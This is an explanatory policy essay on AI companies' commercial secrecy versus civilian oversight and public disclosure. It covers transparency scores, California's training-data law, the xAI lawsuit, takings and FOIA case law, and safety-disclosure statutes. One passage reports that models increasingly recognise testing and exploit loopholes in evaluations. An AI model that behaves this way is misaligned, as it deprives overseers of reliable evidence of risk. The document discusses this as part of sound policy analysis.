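# Civilian oversight of and public access to AI development, and the trade-off with commercial secrecy

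## What AI companies keep secret, from whom and why

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and to the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. These companies hold most of the evidence about how risky the systems are, in training records, test results and logs. Civilian oversight means scrutiny of their work by people and bodies who answer to the public and are outside the company, the military and the intelligence services. Public access means anyone, or any qualified researcher, can use the models or read about how companies build them.

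Civilian oversight and public access both conflict with commercial secrecy. Much of what a company holds is a trade secret, meaning information that has economic value because others do not generally know it and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The companies do not deny that outsiders can observe little, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes with an admission that the world can't see what goes on inside these labs.

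### How companies build a model, and what each stage produces

Developers start with data. They crawl the web, license archives from publishers, pay people to write examples, collect what users type into their products, and generate synthetic text with other models. Then they filter and mix the data. This stage produces a list of sources, a set of contracts and a recipe for the mixture.

The next step is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. This takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which is measured in operations or chips. Pretraining produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Pretraining also produces a loss curve. Loss measures how well the raw model compresses text, and lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science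 officer (Kaplan, 2026), explains that a second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant.

According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and on further training in reasoning. So outsiders can learn less from a single compute figure than they used to, and more of a model's quality comes from algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that give more capability for the same compute.

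The company then tests the model for useful and dangerous abilities. Staff may already be using it for their own work. This is called internal deployment, and it can go on for months before a release, or without one. Companies tend to release models in steps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's account of its steps: internal testing, then trusted outside testers, then a small share of users, then more countries and languages. From this stage on, the company also accumulates usage data and incident records.

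Two disclosures in late 2026 show some of what AI companies usually keep private. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss curve from GPT-3.5 onward, including one unreleased model. He proposed that laboratories use such measures to set limits on themselves, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's curve, noting that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, identified the last three points on Anthropic's charts as unreleased internal models from August, September and November, the last of them well ahead of the company's best public model. Outsiders also relied on the company to correct a common mistake about compute. The article relayed a statement by Anthropic's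 chief architect, Sam McCandlish, that people often overestimate the compute behind Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each.

### Government, vetted outsiders, everyone

Governor Gavin Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers' safety practices somewhat more transparent. In the report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) distinguish between what a company should disclose and who should receive it. The recipients could be government agencies, vetted outsiders such as auditors and contracted evaluators, or the public. Bommasani and colleagues lean towards public disclosure, reasoning that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice when a technology does harm. They accept disclosure to a smaller group where the purpose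 requires it.

A company can tell one of these audiences a great deal and the others nothing, so officials could have complete information for oversight while the public has no access to it. Wan and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as requiring little public disclosure from model developers in particular. The accompanying code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing what they document for the regulator. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider trend in which new laws and voluntary commitments lead companies to share more information privately. The public now knows more about how people use AI and what it may do to jobs, but still does not know how common serious incidents are.

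Anyone can use these AI systems, but hardly anyone outside the companies knows how they were developed. Wan and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 billion consumer users of AI within three years, yet six of the thirteen companies they examined (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) earned no credit for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and architecture. Vetted outsiders may learn more than the public does. Anthropic plans to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, though how much the public learns as a result depends on what the evaluators may publish. If a company showed a model only to an intelligence agency, there would be neither public access nor civilian oversight.

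### Who could exploit what

Whether secrecy is justified depends a lot on what a company is keeping secret. The table sorts the main items by how a rival company or an attacker could use them.

| What the company holds | Use to a rival | Use to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | High: a working copy of the product | High: an attacker can strip out the safeguards |
| Algorithmic secrets | High: more capability for the same compute | Low for most, high for a hostile state that trains its own models |
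| Training data and sources | Considerable: shows what to collect or license | Low, unless it helps someone plant corrupted data |
| Compute figures | Some: hints at cost and efficiency | Very low |
| Evaluation results | Low: companies advertise the good ones | Low for a general finding, high for a working method of attack |
| Incident records | Low | Low once the company has fixed the flaw |
| Internal use | Some: reveals the pace of research and unreleased models | Low |

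Several entries are low in both columns, yet companies often withhold those items. Wan and colleagues suggest that this is because publishing information about risks could increase a company's liability and invite lawsuits from customers, and because copyright litigation makes it unwise to list training data (Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion). The people who would use this information are plaintiffs, customers and regulators. "Commercial secrecy" thus covers protecting a company from the consequences of its conduct as well as protecting its investment from competitors. The need to protect an investment does not automatically justify the other kind of secrecy.

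Security reasons for secrecy also need to be separated by the type of information withheld. Bommasani and colleagues hold that companies can publish general information about risks without weakening security, especially where other models have already shown the same risk. Companies should report specific vulnerabilities first to whoever can fix them. Eight of the thirteen companies that Wan and colleagues scored describe how they protect their model weights from theft, even though one might expect any such description to help a thief. Anthropic and Google are among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

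The California report argues that a company can publish what its competitors already know with little or no loss of advantage, and the public still gains. Companies can give sensitive commercial facts to the government instead, provided that the government keeps them safe. This argument depends on how far the industry is from being Pareto-optimal, the point where nobody can gain on one value without losing on another. Bommasani and colleagues "strongly believe" that AI companies are nowhere near that point, because the technology and its norms are immature and the companies already produce much of the relevant information for their own use. If so, companies can take the first steps towards openness with almost no loss, and the hard trade-off begins only later.

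This is persuasive for facts that become known anyway. Nine of the thirteen companies name the provider of their computing power, for instance, and nobody seems to have suffered from it. But it is hard to establish what competitors know, because a company that wants to keep a fact private has every reason to say that its rivals lack it, and an outsider cannot easily check. Rivals had probably worked out the compute figures for the Claude models long ago, but if public estimates were too high, perhaps theirs were too. The other half of the argument depends on government offices being secure, which Bommasani and colleagues set as a condition and do not try to establish.

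### What companies actually publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that serve as the base for many applications. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and the tests on it; and 36 concern distribution, use and effects. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. The December 2025 edition seems to be the most recent, since *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a study from November 2026, still relies on it.

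| Company | Score out of 100 | Weights of its flagship model |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Open |
| Writer | 72 | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | Closed |
| Google | 41 | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Open |
| Meta | 31 | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | Closed |
| Midjourney | 14 | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | Closed |

The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index is 40.69, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall from 58 to 40 that news reports usually cite is accurate but easy to read too much into, because both the indicators and the list of companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 are new, and the team deliberately made some of the others stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added and scored low, and without them the average is about 49. Stanford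 CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports that 30% of the companies approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. Mistral, which did not write its own report that year, lost 37 points.

Still, some of the decline in transparency is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but stopped in 2025. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) recounts.

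The scores by topic are probably more informative than the average. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. The developers of the models that outside estimates rank as the most compute-intensive disclose the least about compute. Twelve of the thirteen companies published tests of what their model can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. No company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so readers cannot tell whether a model scored well because it is capable or because it was trained on the answers.

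A developer can release a model's weights for anyone to download, known as open weights, and still disclose little else about it. The five developers in the table that release open weights score higher on average than the eight that do not, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, average about 30, while Writer scored 72 with closed weights. Researchers can test how a downloaded model behaves, but the download does not include the company's risk assessments or an account of where the training data came from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

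Wan and colleagues infer from the wide spread of scores that secrecy is mostly a choice, because nothing prevented IBM from reaching 95. That inference seems too quick for the frontier companies, since IBM has much less to lose from disclosure than a company whose methods are its main asset. IBM put the total cost of Granite 3 8B, a small model, at $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want assurances about what they are buying. DeepSeek is better evidence that secrecy is a choice, because it competes near the frontier and still published its training time and hardware.

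The index has other limits as a guide to risk. Each indicator counts for one point, so water use during training counts as much as a risk evaluation. The index also scores a flagship model that the company has released, so it leaves out internal models such as Anthropic's three. It isn't independent support for the California report, because Rishi Bommasani is a lead writer of the report and a leader of the index.

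### The case for scrutiny and the case for secrecy

Advocates of outside access worry most about dangers that the company itself has missed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. More testers would bring methods and suspicions that the company's staff lack, though they would not remove that uncertainty. Bommasani and colleagues add that thousands of outsiders are willing to do such work, most of them with no commercial tie to the developer.

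A company may also find a danger and not disclose it. The California report gives the oil industry as an example. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published a booklet that played down the climate risk, six months after a Stanford engineer had told its own task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The case shows that an industry can withhold what it knows for years, but it isn't evidence that AI companies are doing the same. That is hard to confirm or rule out without access to their records.

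Secrecy also raises concerns about concentrated power, because a few companies make decisions about a technology whose effects, as Bommasani and colleagues note, individuals cannot opt out of. Anthropic reports that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. It has begun to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. If a company keeps its strongest model for internal use, people outside cannot judge how large its advantage has become.

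Companies' first argument for secrecy is that it protects their return on investment. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, and they expect to earn it back from products that others cannot simply copy. IBM's cost breakdown for Granite gives a small-scale example of what copying would save. The company spent $2 million searching for good training settings, as much as on the final pretraining run, and a rival who could read those settings in a paper would not need to repeat the search.

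Companies also keep some information secret to prevent misuse that could harm the public. Someone with the weights of a dangerous model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A detailed account of how a tester got a model to help with a weapon could also enable misuse, at least until the developer has fixed the problem.

The argument that disclosure helps rivals catch up combines a commercial reason for secrecy with a safety reason. If a published method lets a competitor catch up, the company loses revenue. If that competitor is careless about safety or works for a hostile government, everyone also has less time to prepare for what the technology can do. Leads at the frontier are short. Mozilla estimates that the best open-weight models are roughly four months behind the best closed ones, so publishing even one important method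 could erase much of a company's lead.

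## How far trade secret law can resist disclosure

Trade secret law lets a company sue people who steal or leak its secrets, but it does not stop a legislature from requiring the company to publish them. A company that wants to resist has to rely on constitutional protections for property and speech, or on exemptions in the disclosure law.

### The legal definition, and why publication ends the right

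Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it has actual or potential value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. Others must also be unable to find it out readily by proper means. EU Directive 2016/943 sets nearly the same conditions and specifies that a particular combination of facts can be secret even when the individual facts are not. A mixture of well-known public datasets could therefore qualify.

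Both definitions are very broad. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists model architecture, system prompts, compute, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work as things an AI company could claim as trade secrets. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing some capability might qualify. Often nobody knows whether a claim is valid until a court rules on it, and until then the company has a strong incentive to treat doubtful secrets as real ones.

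Trade secret protection lasts only as long as the secrecy. Once a company posts its training recipe on a website, rivals can use it without stealing anything, and no court can make it secret again. A patent holder publishes the invention and can stop others from using it for about twenty years, but a trade secret holder can't stop a rival from using the same method if the rival worked it out independently or by taking apart a product it bought.

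A company can tell a regulator its trade secrets in confidence without losing protection, because the law doesn't require absolute secrecy. Companies already share secrets with employees and contractors under a duty of confidence. US federal employees who disclose a trade secret without legal authority commit a crime. The EU directive expressly preserves any rules that require companies to disclose secrets to the authorities, or to the public, in the public interest.

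### When forced publication takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data before it could sell its pesticides, and it said the data had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. Whether the Fifth Amendment protected each piece of data depended on when Monsanto had submitted it, because Congress had changed the confidentiality rules twice.

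| When Monsanto submitted the data | Rule on confidentiality at the time | Would publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No promise either way | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | The EPA could publish health and safety data | No |

The Court asked whether Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy, meaning that it had spent money justifiably relying on the data staying private. From 1972 to 1978, Monsanto had an explicit statutory guarantee. After 1978, it knew that the EPA might publish the data, and it submitted the data anyway in exchange for permission to sell. A rule announced in advance changes the answer because the company can decide whether access to the market is worth losing the secret.

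The Court left the statute in force because Monsanto could claim compensation for data from the middle period, so Hattingh overstates the ruling by describing it as striking down part of the law. A government that breaks a promise of secrecy may therefore have to compensate the company, but it can still publish the data.

In a footnote to the judgment, the justices reasoned that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If publication reveals that a pesticide has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the company loses money, but the government has not taken a trade secret. By this reasoning, an AI company could seek compensation if disclosure let a rival copy its training method, but not if customers left after reading about the model's failures.

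Two later rulings are more favourable to companies. Hattingh recounts that in 2002 a federal appeals court invalidated a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so could reduce public health risks. Although nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, the judges inferred a reasonable expectation of it from the long American tradition of letting tobacco companies keep their ingredients private. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about growers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop, the Supreme Court held that permission to sell ordinary produce is not a special benefit that the government can trade for constitutional rights. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides. A state that defends AI disclosure as a condition of doing business would therefore do better to show that the product is dangerous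 than to rely on its power over the market.

### What the public can get from a regulator's files

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from US federal agencies, so a secret that a company has given to an agency may still become public. The act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, courts generally required agencies using this exemption to show that release would probably cause substantial competitive harm, at least when companies had to submit the information.

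The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamp payments, and a grocers' trade association fought the request. Six justices sided with the grocers, holding that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The other three would have kept a requirement of genuine harm. Since 2016 agencies have also had to foresee some harm from releasing a record before they withhold it, and lower courts have disagreed about how much of the old test this restores. Still, an AI developer that gives a federal agency its test results under a promise of confidentiality now has a strong claim to keep them from journalists, even if no rival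 could use them.

In 2014 the European Medicines Agency, which assesses medicines for the EU, adopted a policy of publishing the clinical reports that companies submit when seeking approval for a drug. These reports describe how a trial worked and what it found. A company may propose to black out commercially confidential passages, but it has to justify each redaction, and the agency decides whether to accept it. In the first year of publication the agency accepted only about a quarter of the proposed commercial redactions.

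The EU's highest court supported this approach in two judgments of January 22, 2020, both on reports that outsiders had requested under the EU's general rules on access to documents. PTC Therapeutics wanted to withhold a trial report on a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, and MSD Animal Health and Intervet wanted to withhold toxicology studies on a flea and tick treatment. The court rejected the companies' argument that such reports should be presumed confidential as a whole, although its legal adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had agreed with them. It required a company to identify the passages at issue and explain specifically how releasing them would harm its commercial interests, and a hypothetical risk was not enough.

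These judgments are a strong precedent for publishing AI companies' safety tests, but a fairly weak one for publishing their algorithmic secrets. The agency publishes evidence about whether a drug works and is safe, while companies can still keep their manufacturing methods private. Publication also harms drug makers less because EU rules prevent a rival from relying on their trial data to get its own product approved for at least eight years. AI developers lack this protection, and a competitor who reads about a new training method can start using it the next day.

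### California's AB 2013 and the summaries companies posted

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has tested these principles on AI since it took effect on January 1, 2026. As the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* sets out, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets, covering twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
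- how they further the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which may be a range, and their types;
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent;
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose;
- when the developer collected the data and first used them;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

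AB 2013's disclosure duty covers systems released as far back as January 1, 2022. The law exempts systems made solely for security, for flying aircraft or for federal defence users, but it has no exemption for trade secrets. It sets no penalties, but the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

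OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in under 300 words. It lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It puts the total at "trillions of tokens", a token being a short piece of text or other content, and states that some data may be under copyright. It says OpenAI began collecting data around 2018 but names no datasets. OpenAI discloses more in Europe, at least in form. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers a single model, and the European Commission's template for such summaries calls for a list of the most heavily scraped web domains. Any information OpenAI publishes in Europe also ceases to be a trade secret in California.

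Anthropic's document is longer and covers the topics one at a time. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, notes that Anthropic describes using a general-purpose web crawler, while OpenAI does not explain how it collects public data. Anthropic does not name its datasets either. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, argues that the document breaks the law. Anthropic gives the size of its data as "billions of tokens", which Johnston thinks is at least ten thousand times too low, since Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Anthropic refers readers to its model documentation for the collection dates, but Johnston could not find them in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7. The company also does not mention the books it bought and scanned, or the pirated books revealed in litigation. Johnston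 still concedes that the disclosure may be better than those of Anthropic's peers.

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California on December 29, 2025, and posted a summary the next day. It too names only broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties.

These documents would give rivals and researchers very little, and nobody could use them to check whether a developer had trained its model on the tests whose results it reports. The lack of a trade secret exemption made no visible difference, because the companies protected their secrets by writing in general terms. It is unclear whether California will accept such answers, since the statute doesn't define "high-level" and Goodwin's lawyers found no official guidance on how much detail is enough.

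### xAI's claims, and the rulings so far

xAI's case for secrecy rests on the work of choosing data. In its complaint, quoted by Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, the company argues that its datasets "are valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later brief it added that even a partial account of its sources could alert rivals to data worth collecting. That is plausible for an unusual source nobody else has thought of. It is much less plausible for a statement that a company crawls the web.

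xAI makes two versions of the property claim, and Hattingh (2026) argues against both in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*. One is that AB 2013 takes the secrets outright, as if the state had seized land to build a road. Hattingh knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for trade secrets. xAI would have to show that the summary itself reveals a secret, and a developer can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing how.

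xAI's other takings argument is that AB 2013 regulates its trade secrets so heavily that it amounts to a taking. To decide this, a court weighs the economic damage, the public purpose and the company's reasonable expectations. The third factor matters most here. xAI started in 2023 and had built some of its datasets before Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2024. It argues that it relied on a long American tradition of protecting trade secrets. Hattingh answers that states have an equally long tradition of requiring disclosure, including for pesticides and the chemicals in cleaning products, and that nobody could have expected a new industry to stay unregulated.

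*Monsanto* favours California because the Court found no taking of the data that Monsanto submitted before Congress had made any promise. The tobacco ruling favours xAI because the judges accepted custom as sufficient. California's case is stronger for newer models, whose developers knew the rule when they chose the data. It is weakest on the duty to describe models released before 2024, because a company cannot now decide to stay out of a market it entered years ago.

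Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court did not have to decide how far trade secret law can resist disclosure when he refused on March 4, 2026 to suspend California's AI training data law. According to the fullest account of his order, PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. The company acknowledged that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and it never alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way. xAI could have been more specific without revealing secrets to its rivals, because courts routinely accept such details under seal.

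xAI's position has another weak spot. The company describes the summary it posted as free of trade secrets. If that summary satisfies the law, then the law has taken nothing. xAI's answer is that full compliance would require more, and the state has declined to promise that it won't sue, which is why Bernal let the case go ahead. Neither side has yet explained what the missing detail would be.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. When a government makes a company publish something, it compels speech, and the result of a legal challenge depends largely on which of three tests the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes these tests.

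| Test | What the state must show | Position in the xAI case |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law; few laws survive | xAI wants this test |
| *Central Hudson* | A substantial interest, directly advanced, with no more regulation than necessary | Bernal applied this test |
| *Zauderer* | A factual, uncontroversial disclosure, reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | California's supporters want this test |

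Bernal found that the summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products they might use. That ruled out strict scrutiny for the time being. He did not use the lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. Under the *Central Hudson* test, he thought it was too early to judge whether California demands more disclosure than it needs. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his conclusion that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but not a likelihood.

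xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Among those who filed briefs for the state, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) compare the summary to an ingredient label, which consumers may reasonably want for any product. The comparison is apt for the speech claim, but it is awkward for the property claim, given that the tobacco companies won their case over a list of ingredients. At the hearing on November 18, 2026, Popular AI reports, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28. AB 2013 stays in force meanwhile, and the rest of the case is on hold.

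The speech claim also could affect many more laws than the property claim. A legislature can avoid taking trade secrets by letting companies redact them, as some AI safety statutes do, but redaction does not answer an objection to compelled speech, which applies whether or not the information is secret. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports lawyers' fears that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undo disclosure laws in several states, though people on California's side of the case think the company will probably lose. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts about a product rather than judgements on contested questions. Requiring companies to disclose training data sources fits this advice better than requiring them to assess how dangerous a model might be, although the public has more reason to want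 the assessment.

### Exceptions, confidential filing and stewardship

Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception under which a company could not withhold information as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks from a model or how the company manages them. Model weights could stay exempt from disclosure, and companies could still withhold details on security grounds. The proposal also has a constitutional purpose. AI companies do not yet have settled expectations of secrecy, and enacting the exception now would make it harder for them to claim later that they relied on their information staying secret.

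But the company decides first whether the exception applies. It may honestly think that a summary tells the public enough, and words like "reasonably" give it wide discretion. Hattingh therefore adds a review, in which the state attorney general would receive the redactions with the company's reasons and could contest them after hearing the company. The European drug cases suggest that this review would limit secrecy claims more than the exception would. EU access rules contain an exception for an overriding public interest, but the companies lost in 2020 because they had not shown specific harm, so there was no need to weigh the interests. The commercial claims narrowed because the agency was willing to reject them and the companies bore the burden of proof.

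Confidential disclosure to the authorities avoids most of the harm to the company. A regulator could examine the actual list of datasets and check it against the public summary. Hattingh accepts, in xAI's favour, that this might meet part of the public's interest in training data. But it would not help a copyright holder who wants to know whether a model was trained on her work, or a researcher who suspects a fault the regulator has not thought of.

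Under *Argus Leader*, an official who promises secrecy to obtain a document strengthens the case for withholding it from the public. Under *Monsanto*, the same promise may oblige the government to pay if it later publishes the document. Officials who expect to need to publish information should therefore reserve the right to do so as a condition of collecting it. Companies might then share less where sharing is voluntary, so the condition works best where the law requires them to submit the information.

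Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, reject broad exceptions to trade secret protection, which they expect to be uncertain, overbroad and ineffective. They argue that third-party participation and "public-interest stewardship" would better serve the public's right to know, because what people want to know about AI keeps changing and a fixed exception cannot adapt.

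The criticism is right that Hattingh's clause would create uncertainty, since nobody would know what it covers until courts had decided several cases. It is less convincing as an argument against having any exceptions. A steward who finds that the public needs a fact still needs legal authority to release it over the company's objection, and some rule has to define that authority. Exceptions and stewards therefore seem more like complements than alternatives.

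Outsiders already have a role in disclosure in other industries. Hattingh notes that US law on hazardous chemicals lets members of the public petition the government to challenge a company's claim of secrecy. European researchers can request a drug trial report without first persuading the regulator that something is wrong. Similar rights in AI would let people act on suspicions that neither the company nor the state shares. An assessor could read the full document in confidence before deciding how much to release.

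That kind of review takes staff and money. The European Medicines Agency suspended routine publication of new clinical reports for most medicines in late 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and did not begin to resume it until 2023. Its legal power to publish had not changed in the meantime.

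## Laws that make developers publish safety information

Many of the transparency duties now in law resemble proposals in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, published in October 2024, weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, wrote it with Dean Ball, a policy analyst. They disagreed about the vetoed bill but agreed that the public could not sensibly debate AI policy without knowing what the companies were building. They proposed four measures that legislators could impose or companies could adopt on their own. One concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

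| Measure | What Kokotajlo and Ball proposed | Law by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities in development | Tell the public when a company first observes a major new capability | No public duty; California officials get confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Training goals | Publish the document that sets out how a model should behave | No public duty; the EU code has developers give it to the regulator |
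| Safety cases | Publish them, with redactions | Partly: companies publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Whistleblower protection | Protect employees who report violations or extreme risks | In force in California |

Kokotajlo and Ball tried to limit the trade secrets that companies would have to reveal. A company would disclose that a model had reached a capability but not how, and a government institute could publish the notice without naming the company. Outside scientists would read a company's safety case and point out mistakes, but no regulator would have to approve it.

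None of the laws below includes the first measure, which is probably the most ambitious of the four. Its drawbacks are also larger than they look. A rival who learns that something is possible knows that it is worth trying, and with so few companies at the frontier, people would soon work out which one was behind an anonymous notice. Still, the measure would address the main worry behind the proposal, that a very powerful system could exist while only its developer and a few senior officials knew about it.

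### What California, New York and the EU require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first American law to make AI developers publish safety information. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. She signed the final, amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply.

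| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | All general-purpose models, with stricter rules above 10^25 operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million | Any size |
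| Published | Safety framework; a report on each released model | The same, plus a state list of registered developers | Summary of training data; short versions of safety documents where needed to address severe risks |
| For the authority only | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Full safety framework and model reports; incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
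| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 relies on safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will measure and limit severe risks. A copy of the enacted text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased weights. The company decides what to promise on each topic, but it must then keep those promises. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within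 30 days. It also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. SB 53 thus makes voluntary promises legally binding, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

California's legislature softened its bill before passing it. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which records the bill's successive versions, shows that a draft required companies to describe their testing "in specific detail". The final text requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each topic. New York's wording is a little firmer. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that produced the final version of the state's law, requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic.

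When a large developer releases a model, both states require a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. The company can include this in the technical document it already publishes with a model, so the immediate change for the leading companies is modest. The laws probably have most effect on companies that lag behind in publishing and on any that would otherwise stop.

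New York reduced its penalties before the law took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the original maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A first fine is now at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties. Companies below the revenue threshold that train a frontier model must also report incidents, but neither state's list of civil penalties applies to them.

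The EU's regulator receives much more information. Under the code, a developer of a model above the higher threshold gives the EU's AI Office its full safety framework and a full report on the model, including the document on intended behaviour that Kokotajlo and Ball wanted the public to see. The public gets only summaries, and only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce the most severe risks. A developer can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but it must still comply with the AI Act.

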